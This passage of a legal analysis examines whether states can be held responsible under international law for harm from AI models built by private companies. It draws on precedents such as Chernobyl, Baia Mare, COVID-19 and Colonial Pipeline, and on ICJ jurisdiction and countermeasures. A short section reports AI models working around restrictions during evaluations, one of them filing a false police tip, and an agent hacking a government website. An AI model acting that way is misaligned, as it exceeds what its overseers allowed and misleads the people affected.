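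Hungary announced that it would seek compensation from Romania and from Esmeralda, the Australian company that owned half the mine, under both public and private international law. It ruled out a claim against Australia because the Australian state had no part in the business. Some Australian senators wanted their country's environmental laws to apply to its mining companies abroad, but the environment minister replied that other countries should set their own standards.

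An AI developer's home state would usually be in Romania's position rather than Australia's, because the company does its most important work there. But if a developer ran a model through a subsidiary abroad, an injured state might well look first to the country where the subsidiary operated. One of Romania's ministers said the government had sent the plant repeated written warnings over the previous year. Those warnings would have helped Romania show that it had made an effort, but they would also have helped Hungary show that Romania knew of the danger.

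Hungary never sued Romania in an international court. The two countries signed a protocol on preventing pollution in March 2000, about six weeks after the spill. Esmeralda went into receivership the same month, so a claim against the company was worth little.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, so nobody could attribute the accident of April 1986 to a private company. That should have made a claim easier to bring than in most cases, but no affected state brought one.

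The fault was also unusually clear. Malone explains in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1987) that technicians wanted to test how long the reactor would keep producing electricity after a power cut. They switched off the emergency cooling system, removed most of the control rods and disabled the signals that might have shut the reactor down. The Soviet Union acknowledged that its operators had been negligent. It had also failed to warn its neighbours, who learned of the accident after a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm two days later.

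After the Chernobyl accident, farmers across Europe could not sell milk, vegetables or livestock. Italian farmers put their losses at $3.3 million a day, and the West German government thought damage in its country might run into billions. But the worst damage was inside the Soviet Union. Van Dyke (2006), in *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities*, notes that nearly 70 per cent of the radioactive dust fell on Belarus. Belarus was then a Soviet republic and in no position to sue Moscow.

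Malone collected the reactions abroad. West Germany demanded payment for its farmers. Swedish officials considered a lawsuit but thought they probably could not bring one. Britain's agriculture minister said the government was considering a claim but hesitated, because Scandinavian countries might use it as a precedent for acid rain claims against Britain. An Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union for $730.

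The British government then left open the possibility of a claim for years but took no further action. According to Hansard (1986), the record of parliamentary proceedings, it formally reserved its right to compensation on 10 July 1986 and said it would assess the damage before deciding whether to present a claim. Hansard records that when an MP asked in December 1988 whether the prime minister would press Mikhail Gorbachev for compensation, she referred him to the 1986 statement. A minister also referred to that statement in Hansard (1989). According to Hansard, the prime minister told Parliament in 1991 that the Soviet Union had paid nothing and was not a party to the conventions on liability for nuclear damage.

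British taxpayers covered the farmers' losses instead. The government set up three compensation schemes for sheep producers (Hansard). Farmers in Wales alone had received more than £8.9 million, according to *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m* (Brady, 1998).

Lawyers had predicted much of this within weeks. Experts in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* pointed out that the Soviet Union had joined no relevant treaty and had never accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. Malone thought the Soviet Union was certainly responsible in law but that enforcement was virtually impossible.

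After Chernobyl, governments agreed on rules for future nuclear accidents in two 1986 conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. Neither required anyone to settle who should pay for Chernobyl itself. In the view of the United Nations University, the conventions consolidated duties to notify and consult that states had failed to agree on at the 1972 Stockholm environment conference.

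The Soviet Union had paid for a smaller radioactive accident a few years earlier, after its nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Van Dyke recounts that Canada spent C$14 million on the clean-up, claimed about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981, with no Soviet admission of liability. Canada could rely on a 1972 treaty that makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. The treaty may help explain why the Soviet Union paid, but much less money was also at stake, and the Soviet government could settle with Canada without inviting claims from many European countries.

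### Haze from plantation fires

Smoke from burning peatland in Sumatra and Borneo drifts over Singapore and Malaysia in many dry seasons. Companies and small farmers start many of the fires to clear land, often for oil palm or pulpwood. The World Bank put the cost of the 2015 fires to Indonesia at about $16 billion. *Public health impacts of the severe haze in Equatorial Asia in September–October 2015* (Koplitz et al., 2016) estimated that the smoke caused about 100,300 early deaths, with 91,600 in Indonesia, 6,500 in Malaysia and 2,200 in Singapore. Indonesia therefore had much stronger reasons to stop the burning than any foreign claim could have given it.

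A claim against Indonesia for lack of due diligence looks plausible on the facts. Indonesian law forbids most burning of this kind, the government knows that it recurs, and enforcement has often been poor. In June 2013 President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono apologised to Singapore and Malaysia for the smoke, but neither country brought a claim.

Indonesia's neighbours have relied mainly on regional cooperation to deal with haze from its fires, and they have tended to explain their approach that way. Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed a treaty on haze in 2002, under which states settle disputes by consultation or negotiation. Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014. That year Singapore passed a law that allows it to prosecute companies, and victims to sue them, when fires abroad cause haze in Singapore. The law targets companies rather than Indonesia's government, but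 Indonesia still protested in 2016 when Singapore obtained a court warrant to question a company director.

Singapore and Malaysia were also open to criticism themselves. In 2013 Indonesian officials pointed out that some of the plantation companies had Singaporean or Malaysian owners. A claim that Indonesia had failed to control these companies would have prompted questions about what Singapore and Malaysia had done about them.

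### COVID-19 and Missouri's lawsuit

By its third anniversary, the COVID-19 pandemic had caused more than 600 million confirmed infections, perhaps 20 million deaths and many trillions of dollars in losses (Miller, *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, 2023). Miller argues that if regulatory failures in China caused the pandemic, China may have breached the rule against serious cross-border harm. Miller proposes following the model of the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, with a remedy that accounts for how far other states worsened their own losses.

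Miller does not try to establish what happened in Wuhan, and a claimant would struggle to do so without China's cooperation. The proposed reduction would matter too, since many governments handled the pandemic badly. A home state accused over an AI-enabled attack would make a similar argument if the victims had neglected basic security.

No state has taken China to an international court over the pandemic. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and China then imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine, officially because of unfair pricing. Other governments could see that even asking for an investigation might be expensive. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in May 2020 to a review of the international response, and in 2025 they adopted a new pandemic agreement. Miller acknowledges that states are free to set aside their legal interests and focus on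 containing the disease.

In April 2020 Missouri sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and several Chinese institutions in an American court over COVID-19. American law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits, but they can lose it for commercial activity. In January 2024 a federal appeals court allowed only the allegation that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment to proceed, because it treated hoarding as commercial activity. It blocked the allegations that China had let the virus spread and concealed the danger.

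China did not appear in court, and in March 2025 a judge issued a default judgment ordering it to pay Missouri about $24 billion. Missouri began looking for Chinese assets to seize. By the end of 2025 it had collected nothing, and public bodies in Wuhan had sued Missouri in a Chinese court for about $50 billion.

The size of the judgment is misleading because no court decided, after hearing both sides, that China had done anything wrong. The part of the case that resembled a due-diligence claim failed early. A similar suit over an AI model would probably face the same obstacle, because supervising a company is a governmental activity, not a commercial one.

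### Which states accept due diligence in cyberspace

For years, governments have accused one another of sheltering hackers, but no international court has yet held a state responsible for failing to stop them. Governments also disagree about whether the law requires them to try. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) compares their published positions.

| Position as of 2023 | Governments |
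|---|---|
| Due diligence in cyberspace is legally binding | Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland, among others |
| No binding rule, or not enough evidence of one | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| Undecided | Canada |

By then, more than 25 states had described the duty as binding, but they differed on when a state had to act. Japan expected a state to act at least when another state had sent it a credible warning. The Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland thought the duty applied even if a state did not know but should have known. Only Costa Rica and Norway also relied on the duty to prevent transboundary harm, which most closely fits a complaint about lax supervision of an AI developer.

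Those who reject a binding duty worry about its cost and about how little has been said about what it requires. They also worry that, if the duty is binding, a government that misjudges what is reasonable could face countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a wronged state may take to make a wrongdoer comply. Another reason, which governments are less likely to mention publicly, is that a state may knowingly leave hackers on its territory alone because acting against them would reveal how it watches them. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* cites leaked American intelligence material as evidence that such deliberate inaction is common.

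The American position matters for AI because the US government would be unlikely to concede the point in a claim about an American model. France, where Mistral is based, has taken the opposite view, so a claimant could at least cite the French government's own policy in a claim about a Mistral model.

### What the United States did after Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel for the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. President Biden said that there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but that the criminals were in Russia and the authorities there "have some responsibility to deal with this".

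*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* treats the incident as a model case for a binding duty, because under one the United States could have demanded action from Russia without proving that Russia was involved in the attack. The Biden administration did not make that legal argument. The United States had said that a state notified of harmful activity on its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity", but only as a matter of responsible conduct. To accuse Russia of breaking a binding rule, the United States would have had to accept the same rule for itself.

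American officials used other means, recovering about half the ransom in June 2021. At a summit in Geneva that month, Biden gave Putin a list of sectors that should be off limits to attack, and the two governments began talks on ransomware. The US government later offered up to $10 million for information about DarkSide's leaders and imposed sanctions on cryptocurrency exchanges that handled ransom payments.

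In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware group at American request. A US official said that one of them was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Within eight months of the attack, diplomatic pressure had achieved more than most lawsuits could have. However, Russia was massing troops on Ukraine's border at the time and may have wanted to show the value of cooperating with it. The cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded in February.

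### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

AI-assisted attacks became much more common in autumn 2026. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. Many of these breaches probably involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide.

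An injured state could in theory complain that a developer's home state had allowed the release of an open model without adequate safeguards, but it would first have to find out which model the attackers had used. The British agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and the home state would cite that in its defence.

Some incidents involved no criminal. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

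The government-run sites identified in Anthropic's report were American, so these incidents gave no foreign government an obvious claim. The OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian government website comes closer to supporting a claim between states, but there is no public sign that Australia has accused the United States of breaking international law over it. Such an accusation would be hard to reconcile with Australia's published view that a state should act when it is aware of wrongful cyber activity on its territory, because the American government would presumably say that it had not known what the agent was doing.

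Foreign regulators have been much more willing to act against companies. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over its handling of personal data. A year later Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator also announced legal action against xAI and the social network X. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. The company restricted the image tools, and Indonesia and Malaysia had restored access by early February.

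Blocking Grok took days and needed nobody's consent, while a claim against the United States would have taken years and might never have reached a court. This helps explain why governments prefer to regulate access to their markets. But a block protects only people who would have used the service in that country. It does little to protect a hospital from criminals attacking from abroad, and almost nothing once copies of a model circulate freely.

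The United States and China have also started to deal with AI incidents through diplomacy. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for communicating about incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the convention on early notification that followed Chernobyl, except that the two governments agreed on it before a comparable disaster. A warning sent through it could later serve as proof that the government receiving it knew of a danger. That might make a claim easier, but it might also make officials more careful about what they write.

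As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have formally invoked another state's responsibility for harm done by a private company's AI model. A government could do so without going to court, by notifying the other state of its claim and saying what it wants done. Some complaints may be confidential, and most of the serious incidents are only months old. Still, several governments could have made such a claim publicly and chose to do something else.

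### Why decided cases are a poor sample

Cases that reach judgment differ systematically from those that don't. The classic explanation is Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), a study of ordinary lawsuits. It assumes that both sides estimate the claimant's chance of winning and settle whenever some sum would leave both better off than a trial would.

Suppose that J is the amount at stake, Pc is the claimant's estimate of its chance of winning, and Pd is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, and S is what a settlement would cost them. They go to trial only if:

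(Pc − Pd) × J > C − S

In a dispute over $100 million, a trial might cost $10 million more than a settlement. If both sides think the claimant has a 90 per cent chance of winning, they will settle for about $90 million. If both think the chance is 5 per cent, they will settle for very little or the claimant will give up. They will go to trial if the claimant puts its chance at 60 per cent and the defendant puts it at 40, because they then disagree by $20 million about what the claim is worth, and settling would save only $10 million.

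Clear cases therefore tend to end before judgment, whichever side they favour. Priest and Klein showed that, when both sides have the same amount at stake, claimants should win roughly half of the remaining cases, even if most defendants across all disputes are at fault. The result changes if one side has more to lose than the sum in dispute, for instance because it expects the same rule to apply to it in later cases. That side will settle the cases it is likely to lose and fight those it is likely to win.

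The sample is even less representative for disputes between states. A defendant state can often refuse to appear before any court, which weakens the threat that normally produces a settlement. Governments also worry about precedent, so the home state of several frontier developers might pay for one embarrassing accident, without admitting liability, to avoid a ruling that could be used against it in later cases. The Soviet Union likewise paid Canada without admitting liability. There could therefore be many breaches even though few judgments go against states.

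### Three explanations for the silence

The most reassuring explanation is that states mostly comply. Some accidents will happen even under the careful supervision that due diligence requires. Among the disasters above, the best evidence of compliance is Romania's warnings to the mine at Baia Mare, though a tribunal might have asked why Romania did no more than warn. Chernobyl is clear evidence against this explanation, and Indonesia's apology doesn't support it either. But a list of disasters, like the list of decided cases, leaves out the accidents that careful governments prevented, so compliance could be common without showing up here.

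Private settlement explains Sandoz well and fits a broader pattern in how governments have dealt with dangerous industries. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in 1967 and polluted the English Channel, liability under traditional maritime law came to $48. In *Private or International Liability for Transnational Environmental Damage*, Doeker and Gehring report that states responded by making tanker owners liable, requiring insurance and setting up a fund that the oil industry paid for, but never seriously discussed making the ship's flag state liable. In *State Liability for Accidental Transnational Environmental Damage by Private Persons*, Handl (1980) saw the same trend towards holding private actors to account and giving foreign victims access to the courts of the polluter's country.

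If governments set up a similar fund for AI accidents, the lack of interstate claims would be partly deliberate. Victims might do quite well out of it, but these schemes don't always serve them. Doeker and Gehring show that the nuclear conventions of the 1960s protected suppliers by placing all liability on the plant operator, and limited what the operator had to pay. The global convention allowed a limit as low as $5 million.

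Scholars disagree about how often states settle among themselves. Van Dyke argues that states accept a duty to compensate for nuclear harm, citing the Cosmos payment and the $2 million that the United States gave Japan in 1955 after fallout from a nuclear test injured a fishing crew. Doeker and Gehring found that compensation for cross-border environmental damage was very rare, and that when it was paid, it usually rested on a special treaty or carried no admission of a duty. They argue that states avoid admitting such a duty because it would mean classifying a profitable activity as unlawful. Their view seems to fit the record here better, since both of Van Dyke's examples involved the state's own activities rather than a company it had failed to supervise.

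The best explanation for why states brought no claims over Chernobyl is that they thought claiming would be futile. Swedish officials doubted that they could sue, outside lawyers agreed, and Britain reserved its rights for years without using them. The same belief probably explains much of the lack of claims over COVID-19, though it is hard to separate from fear of Chinese retaliation.

Britain's worry about acid rain does not fit neatly into any of these explanations. The minister feared that a claim might succeed and that other countries would then use the same rule against Britain. The same concern could have restrained France on the Rhine and Singapore over the haze, and it is consistent with American caution about cyberattacks from Russia. It would be strongest between the United States and China, since each would hesitate to set a rule about AI supervision that the other could use against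 it. A country with no frontier AI developers has less reason to avoid making a claim.

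## The need for the defendant state's consent

A government that is willing to bring a claim still needs a court with the power to decide it. State B's own courts can try a company or a criminal without their consent, but an international court cannot decide a claim against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) links this rule to states' freedom to choose how they settle disputes, for example by negotiating instead of going to court.

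### How states consent

Two states that already have a dispute can send it to a court by special agreement. This works best when both would rather have a ruling than keep arguing, as in many border disputes. Vermeer and Akande count 18 cases that reached the ICJ by special agreement, out of 150 contentious cases filed there by December 2019.

A claimant can also file first and invite the defendant to accept the Court's jurisdiction, which accounts for another ten cases on the Court's list. Defendants usually don't accept if they have much to lose. In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications against nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament. Six of them, including the United States, China and France, had not already accepted the Court's jurisdiction and did not accept it in response, so those cases never began.

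Most of the others, 111 of the 150, rested on consent that the defendant had given before the case. Claimants relied in 59 of the 111 on compromissory clauses, which let one party to a treaty take another to court over disputes about that treaty. In 53 they relied on optional clause declarations, each a standing acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has made one. In 30 they relied on general treaties for settling disputes. Some claimants combined these.

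### Where the home states of AI developers stand

Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number of states that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice to 75, fewer than four in ten UN members (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). Major countries where the main AI developers are based are missing from the United Nations' list, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*.

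| State | Example of a developer | Declaration | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | Ended in 1986 | |
| China | DeepSeek | None by the present government | |
| France | Mistral | Ended in 1974 | |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Yes | Claims without six months' notice; disputes with present or former Commonwealth members; most nuclear weapons disputes |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Claims without six months' notice; disputes with Commonwealth members; some fisheries disputes |
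| Japan | Sakana AI | Yes | Disputes about marine living resources |
| South Korea | Naver | None | |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | None | |

France and the United States both withdrew their acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction after other states sued them. France did so while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for supporting armed rebels. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude disputes with Central American countries, but the ICJ ruled that its declaration accepting jurisdiction required six months' notice for such a change. The United States then withdrew its acceptance entirely.

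Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still has a declaration, but Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, doubts that it has any compulsory effect. Since 2017 a state has had to give Britain at least six months' written notice before suing, and Britain can change or withdraw its declaration at any time, with immediate effect. If B gave notice of a claim about a model built in London, Britain would have at least six months to exclude that claim.

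Canada adopted almost the same wording in August 2023. Two months earlier, Iran had sued Canada one day after making its own declaration. British and Canadian officials described the notice period as a chance to negotiate. Penny replies that a defendant has less reason to compromise if it can prevent the case from going to court. Nobody has tested these terms. If the ICJ found them invalid, it might treat the whole declaration as void, which would also leave B with no case. B's best hope would be that the British government would find it too embarrassing to withdraw in the middle of negotiations.

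A home state could also openly exclude AI disputes from the ICJ's jurisdiction. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its fisheries enforcement in part of the Atlantic, two days before a law allowing it to police foreign boats there took effect. When Spain sued over Canada's seizure of a trawler, the ICJ upheld the exclusion. The court said states sometimes make such exclusions because "they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy".

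### The hospital claim against the United States

Suppose that state A is the United States. It could sign a special agreement with B, as it did with Canada over the Trail smelter, but the United States was the claimant in that case. An American administration would have little reason to volunteer as the defendant in a dispute over a leading domestic industry. B couldn't rely on its own optional clause declaration, if it has one, because the United States doesn't have one. The remaining possible basis for jurisdiction is a treaty.

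| Treaty | Fit with the hospital attack | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention (1948) | None, unless the attackers meant to destroy a protected group | Must consent to each case | Opted out of the court clause |
| Conventions on terrorist bombings (1997) and terrorism financing (1999) | Poor, because the attackers wanted money | Opted out of both court clauses | Opted out of both court clauses |
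| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | Arguable, through the right to life | Party; no ICJ clause | Signed but not ratified; no ICJ clause |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Partial: states must make hacking a crime | Party; goes to court only if both sides agree | Not a party |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Partial, for the same reason | Did not sign at the opening in 2025 | Signed; can opt out of the court clause when ratifying |

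The covenant looks the most promising because patients died, but neither of the two UN human rights covenants of 1966 provides for ICJ jurisdiction, according to a survey of court clauses by the Council of Europe (2012). B would also have to show that the United States owed duties under the covenant to patients in another country, which American governments have long denied.

B might do slightly better if it had an old treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States. Under the 1953 treaty between the United States and Japan, disputes about the treaty's meaning go to the ICJ, so if B were Japan, it could bring a case there. But it would struggle to find a promise that the United States had broken, because the treaty mainly protects Japanese people and companies in America and trade between the two countries, rather than hospitals in Osaka. The United States also ended similar treaties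 with Nicaragua and Iran after those countries used them to sue.

### The same claim against China

China has not made a declaration accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, and it has opted out of the clauses in the genocide and terrorism treaties that an injured state might use to bring a case there. It could still consent by special agreement, but it has never been a party to a contentious case at the ICJ, and agreeing to one over one of its AI companies would be a remarkable change of policy.

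China is, however, bound by a clause in the constitution of the World Health Organization, which the United States left in January 2026. The clause refers disputes about the constitution to the ICJ if negotiation and the organisation's assembly fail to settle them. Some lawyers suggested using it over COVID-19. But B would struggle to find a duty to supervise AI developers in the constitution, which deals mostly with how the organisation works and what members must report to it. In 2006 the ICJ refused to let the Democratic Republic of the Congo use the same clause against Rwanda.

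China's conduct in the South China Sea case suggests that it would refuse to take part even if B found a suitable treaty. The *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2014) says that China rejected the Philippines' notice of arbitration and sent it back. The tribunal went ahead because China had consented to compulsory arbitration when it joined the law of the sea convention. A state that has given valid consent cannot stop a case by staying away, although it can make the evidence much harder to obtain.

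### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty on AI could give B both a duty that fits and a court. The only binding treaty so far that is open to states worldwide provides part of the duty and no court. It comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI activities, to the extent that these could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It can either apply the convention's principles to companies or take other suitable measures.

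The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exclusion would weaken B's best argument, which is that A should have examined the model before its release.

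If two parties disagree about the convention, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", including the conference of the parties. B could not take A to court unless A agreed. The convention forbids nearly all reservations, which the negotiators probably found easy to accept because there was no court clause for a state to opt out of.

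The treaty is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China, and only the European Union had ratified.

### A wider choice of claimants, but not of defendants

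If the defendant state has accepted jurisdiction, the claimant no longer always has to be the state that suffered the harm. When The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019, Myanmar objected that The Gambia had no stake in the dispute. The natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had taken in large numbers of Rohingya refugees. But Bangladesh had made a reservation to the Genocide Convention's clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, and Myanmar argued that this also barred less affected states from suing.

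The International Court of Justice rejected the objection in 2022 by fifteen votes to one. It reasoned that each party to the Genocide Convention owes its duties under the treaty to all the others, because they share an interest in preventing genocide. Any party can therefore sue over a breach, even if none of the victims are its nationals. The court added that if only states with a special interest could sue, often no state could, because governments frequently commit genocide against their own people.

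The ruling could help with AI if a future treaty created duties owed to all its members and included a clause letting a court hear disputes. A country that depended on American trade or military protection could then let a less dependent one bring the lawsuit. Without such a treaty, the ruling adds little. A state's duty not to let companies cause harm across a border looks more like a duty to the harmed state than a duty to all states, although a risk of worldwide catastrophe would strengthen the argument that it is owed to all.

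The ICJ made these limits clear in *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025). Sudan accused the UAE of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, in genocide against the Masalit people of West Darfur. The UAE had joined the Genocide Convention in 2005 with a reservation to the clause that lets the ICJ hear disputes, and Sudan had not objected at the time. Sudan later argued that the reservation's wording was too vague to exclude the case, and that a reservation of this kind might be invalid because it defeated the convention's purpose.

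The Court rejected both arguments. It held that the reservation could only mean that the UAE refused ICJ jurisdiction over all disputes under the convention. It also held that the reservation was valid, because it affected how parties settle disputes and left the ban on genocide untouched. The judges voted fourteen to two to refuse Sudan's request for provisional measures, which are binding orders to prevent irreparable damage while a case is pending. They voted nine to seven to remove the case from the Court's list, two months after Sudan had filed it. The seven who opposed removal would not necessarily have decided the case in Sudan's favour. Shrivastava (2025), in *Removing Sudan v UAE from the ICJ's General List*, notes that observers had widely expected the Court to find that it lacked jurisdiction.

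The Court stressed that the UAE must still obey the Genocide Convention. The United States or China would likewise still be bound by its legal obligations after a failed AI claim. But since the ICJ could not examine an allegation of genocide without the state's consent, it would be very unlikely to waive that requirement for a claim that a state had supervised a software company too loosely.

### When the case turns on a state that is not in court

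B might give up on the home state and look for another country that was involved in developing or running the model. An American company might train a model in a data centre in the Gulf, on chips that a Taiwanese factory made with Dutch machines, and serve customers from computers in Germany. Germany and the Netherlands have both made optional clause declarations.

B would then face another obstacle, because the ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the responsibility of a state that has not consented. It established this rule in 1954, in a dispute that grew out of *Corfu Channel*. Albania had not paid Britain the compensation it owed, so Britain sought gold belonging to Albania's national bank, which German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. Italy claimed the same gold because Albania had nationalised the bank at the expense of Italian shareholders. The court could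 not assess Italy's claim without deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. The ICJ applied the same rule in 1995 when it dismissed Portugal's case against Australia over seabed oil near East Timor, because it would have had to judge whether Indonesia was lawfully in the territory.

The rule does not protect every state that shares the blame. In 1992 the ICJ let Nauru sue Australia alone over damage from phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had also been formally responsible for the island. The court could judge Australia's conduct without first judging theirs.

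Much would therefore depend on how B framed its case. If it accused Germany of helping the United States to breach its duty, the judges would first have to decide whether the United States had breached that duty, so they would decline to rule. B could instead accuse Germany of failing to supervise a data centre on German territory. That case could go ahead, but it would be much smaller, because the model's home state had far more power over the model than Germany did.

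A similar difficulty could arise if the attackers worked for state C's intelligence service, because B's claim that somebody should have stopped them might then depend on a finding that C had broken the law.

### Advisory opinions

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no state has a veto. The Court does not need the consent of the states concerned, because its opinion does not bind them. In 2019 it gave an advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands over the objection of Britain, which had never agreed to litigate the matter with Mauritius.

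B could not request an advisory opinion by itself. It would have to persuade a majority in the General Assembly, as Vanuatu and its allies did to obtain the 2025 opinion on climate change. Most UN members have no frontier developer to protect, so a request on AI might well succeed. Going through a UN agency would be riskier. In 1996 the ICJ refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's work, but answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

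It would be useful to ask what a state must do to stop companies under its jurisdiction from releasing AI models that cause serious harm abroad. The answer could settle whether due diligence covers software at all, which is one of B's main problems. But it would not establish that A had been careless about this model, or award the hospitals anything. The judges might also answer in terms too general to guide a regulator, as they did when they called the standard for climate harm "stringent".

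An advisory opinion could even make governments less willing to accept the ICJ's jurisdiction. Canada narrowed its acceptance less than five months after the General Assembly asked the court for an opinion on climate change. Penny finds it unclear whether fear of climate claims played a part, but the opinion increased the risk of losing such a claim.

### Countermeasures

B can also act without a court. Some steps, such as ending aid or expelling diplomats, are unfriendly but lawful. Banning the model from its market may also be lawful, unless B has promised access in a trade agreement. B can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if A had not broken the law first. For example, B might suspend American airlines' landing rights under an aviation treaty or stop protecting the copyright of American software.

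The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set conditions for countermeasures. B must first call on A to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights in the meantime. It can act only against A, and only to make A comply, not to punish it. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and they must end once A has complied. B cannot use force or violate fundamental human rights, so it could not hack American hospitals in return.

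Nobody has to approve the measures beforehand, so B acts at its own risk. If a tribunal later found that A had taken reasonable care, B would have broken the law. This risk is greater with due diligence than with a duty whose content is settled.

The proportionality rule leaves states some room to take countermeasures. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted that the United States could threaten to stop some Air France flights after France refused to let an American airline switch to smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris. Both countries were rich and had about the same amount to lose.

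Antigua and Barbuda had less success against the United States, even though it won a World Trade Organization case over American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators set a limit of $21 million a year on the American intellectual property rights it could disregard. It received formal permission to do so in 2013, but a decade later it had still not used that permission. B would probably have neither a favourable ruling nor official authorisation. It would also have to consider how the United States or China could retaliate, as China did against Australia after Australia asked for an inquiry into COVID-19.

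Countermeasures would have more weight if several states took them together, but the law is unsettled on whether states that have suffered no injury can take them on behalf of one that has. The International Law Commission left the question open. In 2019, Estonia argued that they could do so in response to cyber operations, and France took the opposite view. A large bloc such as the European Union may not need collective countermeasures, since it can use access to its market as leverage instead.

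## Proving fault and causation

If state B finds a court with jurisdiction over state A, B must prove that A knew, or should have known, that the company's model was dangerous, and that A supervised the company too loosely. To get compensation for the hospitals, B must also prove that A's failure caused their losses. The company and A's officials hold most of the evidence on each point.

### How much proof the Court requires

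The state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. In *Armed Activities* (2022), the judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice said it may apply this rule flexibly when the defendant is better placed to establish a fact. It also lets a claimant that cannot get direct proof rely more on inference and circumstantial evidence. But it will not presume that a document nobody produced would have supported the claimant.

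The ICJ has no single standard of proof, and it requires more certainty for graver accusations. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* it required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty that Serbia had failed to prevent it. Careless regulation is a much less serious charge, so B could probably succeed with somewhat weaker evidence, though it can't know in advance how much weaker.

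The Court prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it pays particular attention to a state's admissions against its own interest. It is cautious about material a party prepared for the case. A memo in which A's regulator worried about the model before its release would therefore help B far more than an expert report B commissioned afterwards.

### What A should have known

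In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ found that Albania must have known about the mines, which was an inference about what its officials actually knew. The Court sent naval experts to the coast to test what lookouts could see at night, and the experts concluded that the lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. A "should have known" standard is easier for a claimant to meet, because it covers what a careful government would have found out, even if no official had heard of the danger.

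The Court reasoned similarly about Serbia. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the authorities in Belgrade had no information that made genocide certain, but they "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk" once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica. If the judges followed that approach, B would have to prove that A should have known of a serious risk, not of the criminals' plan.

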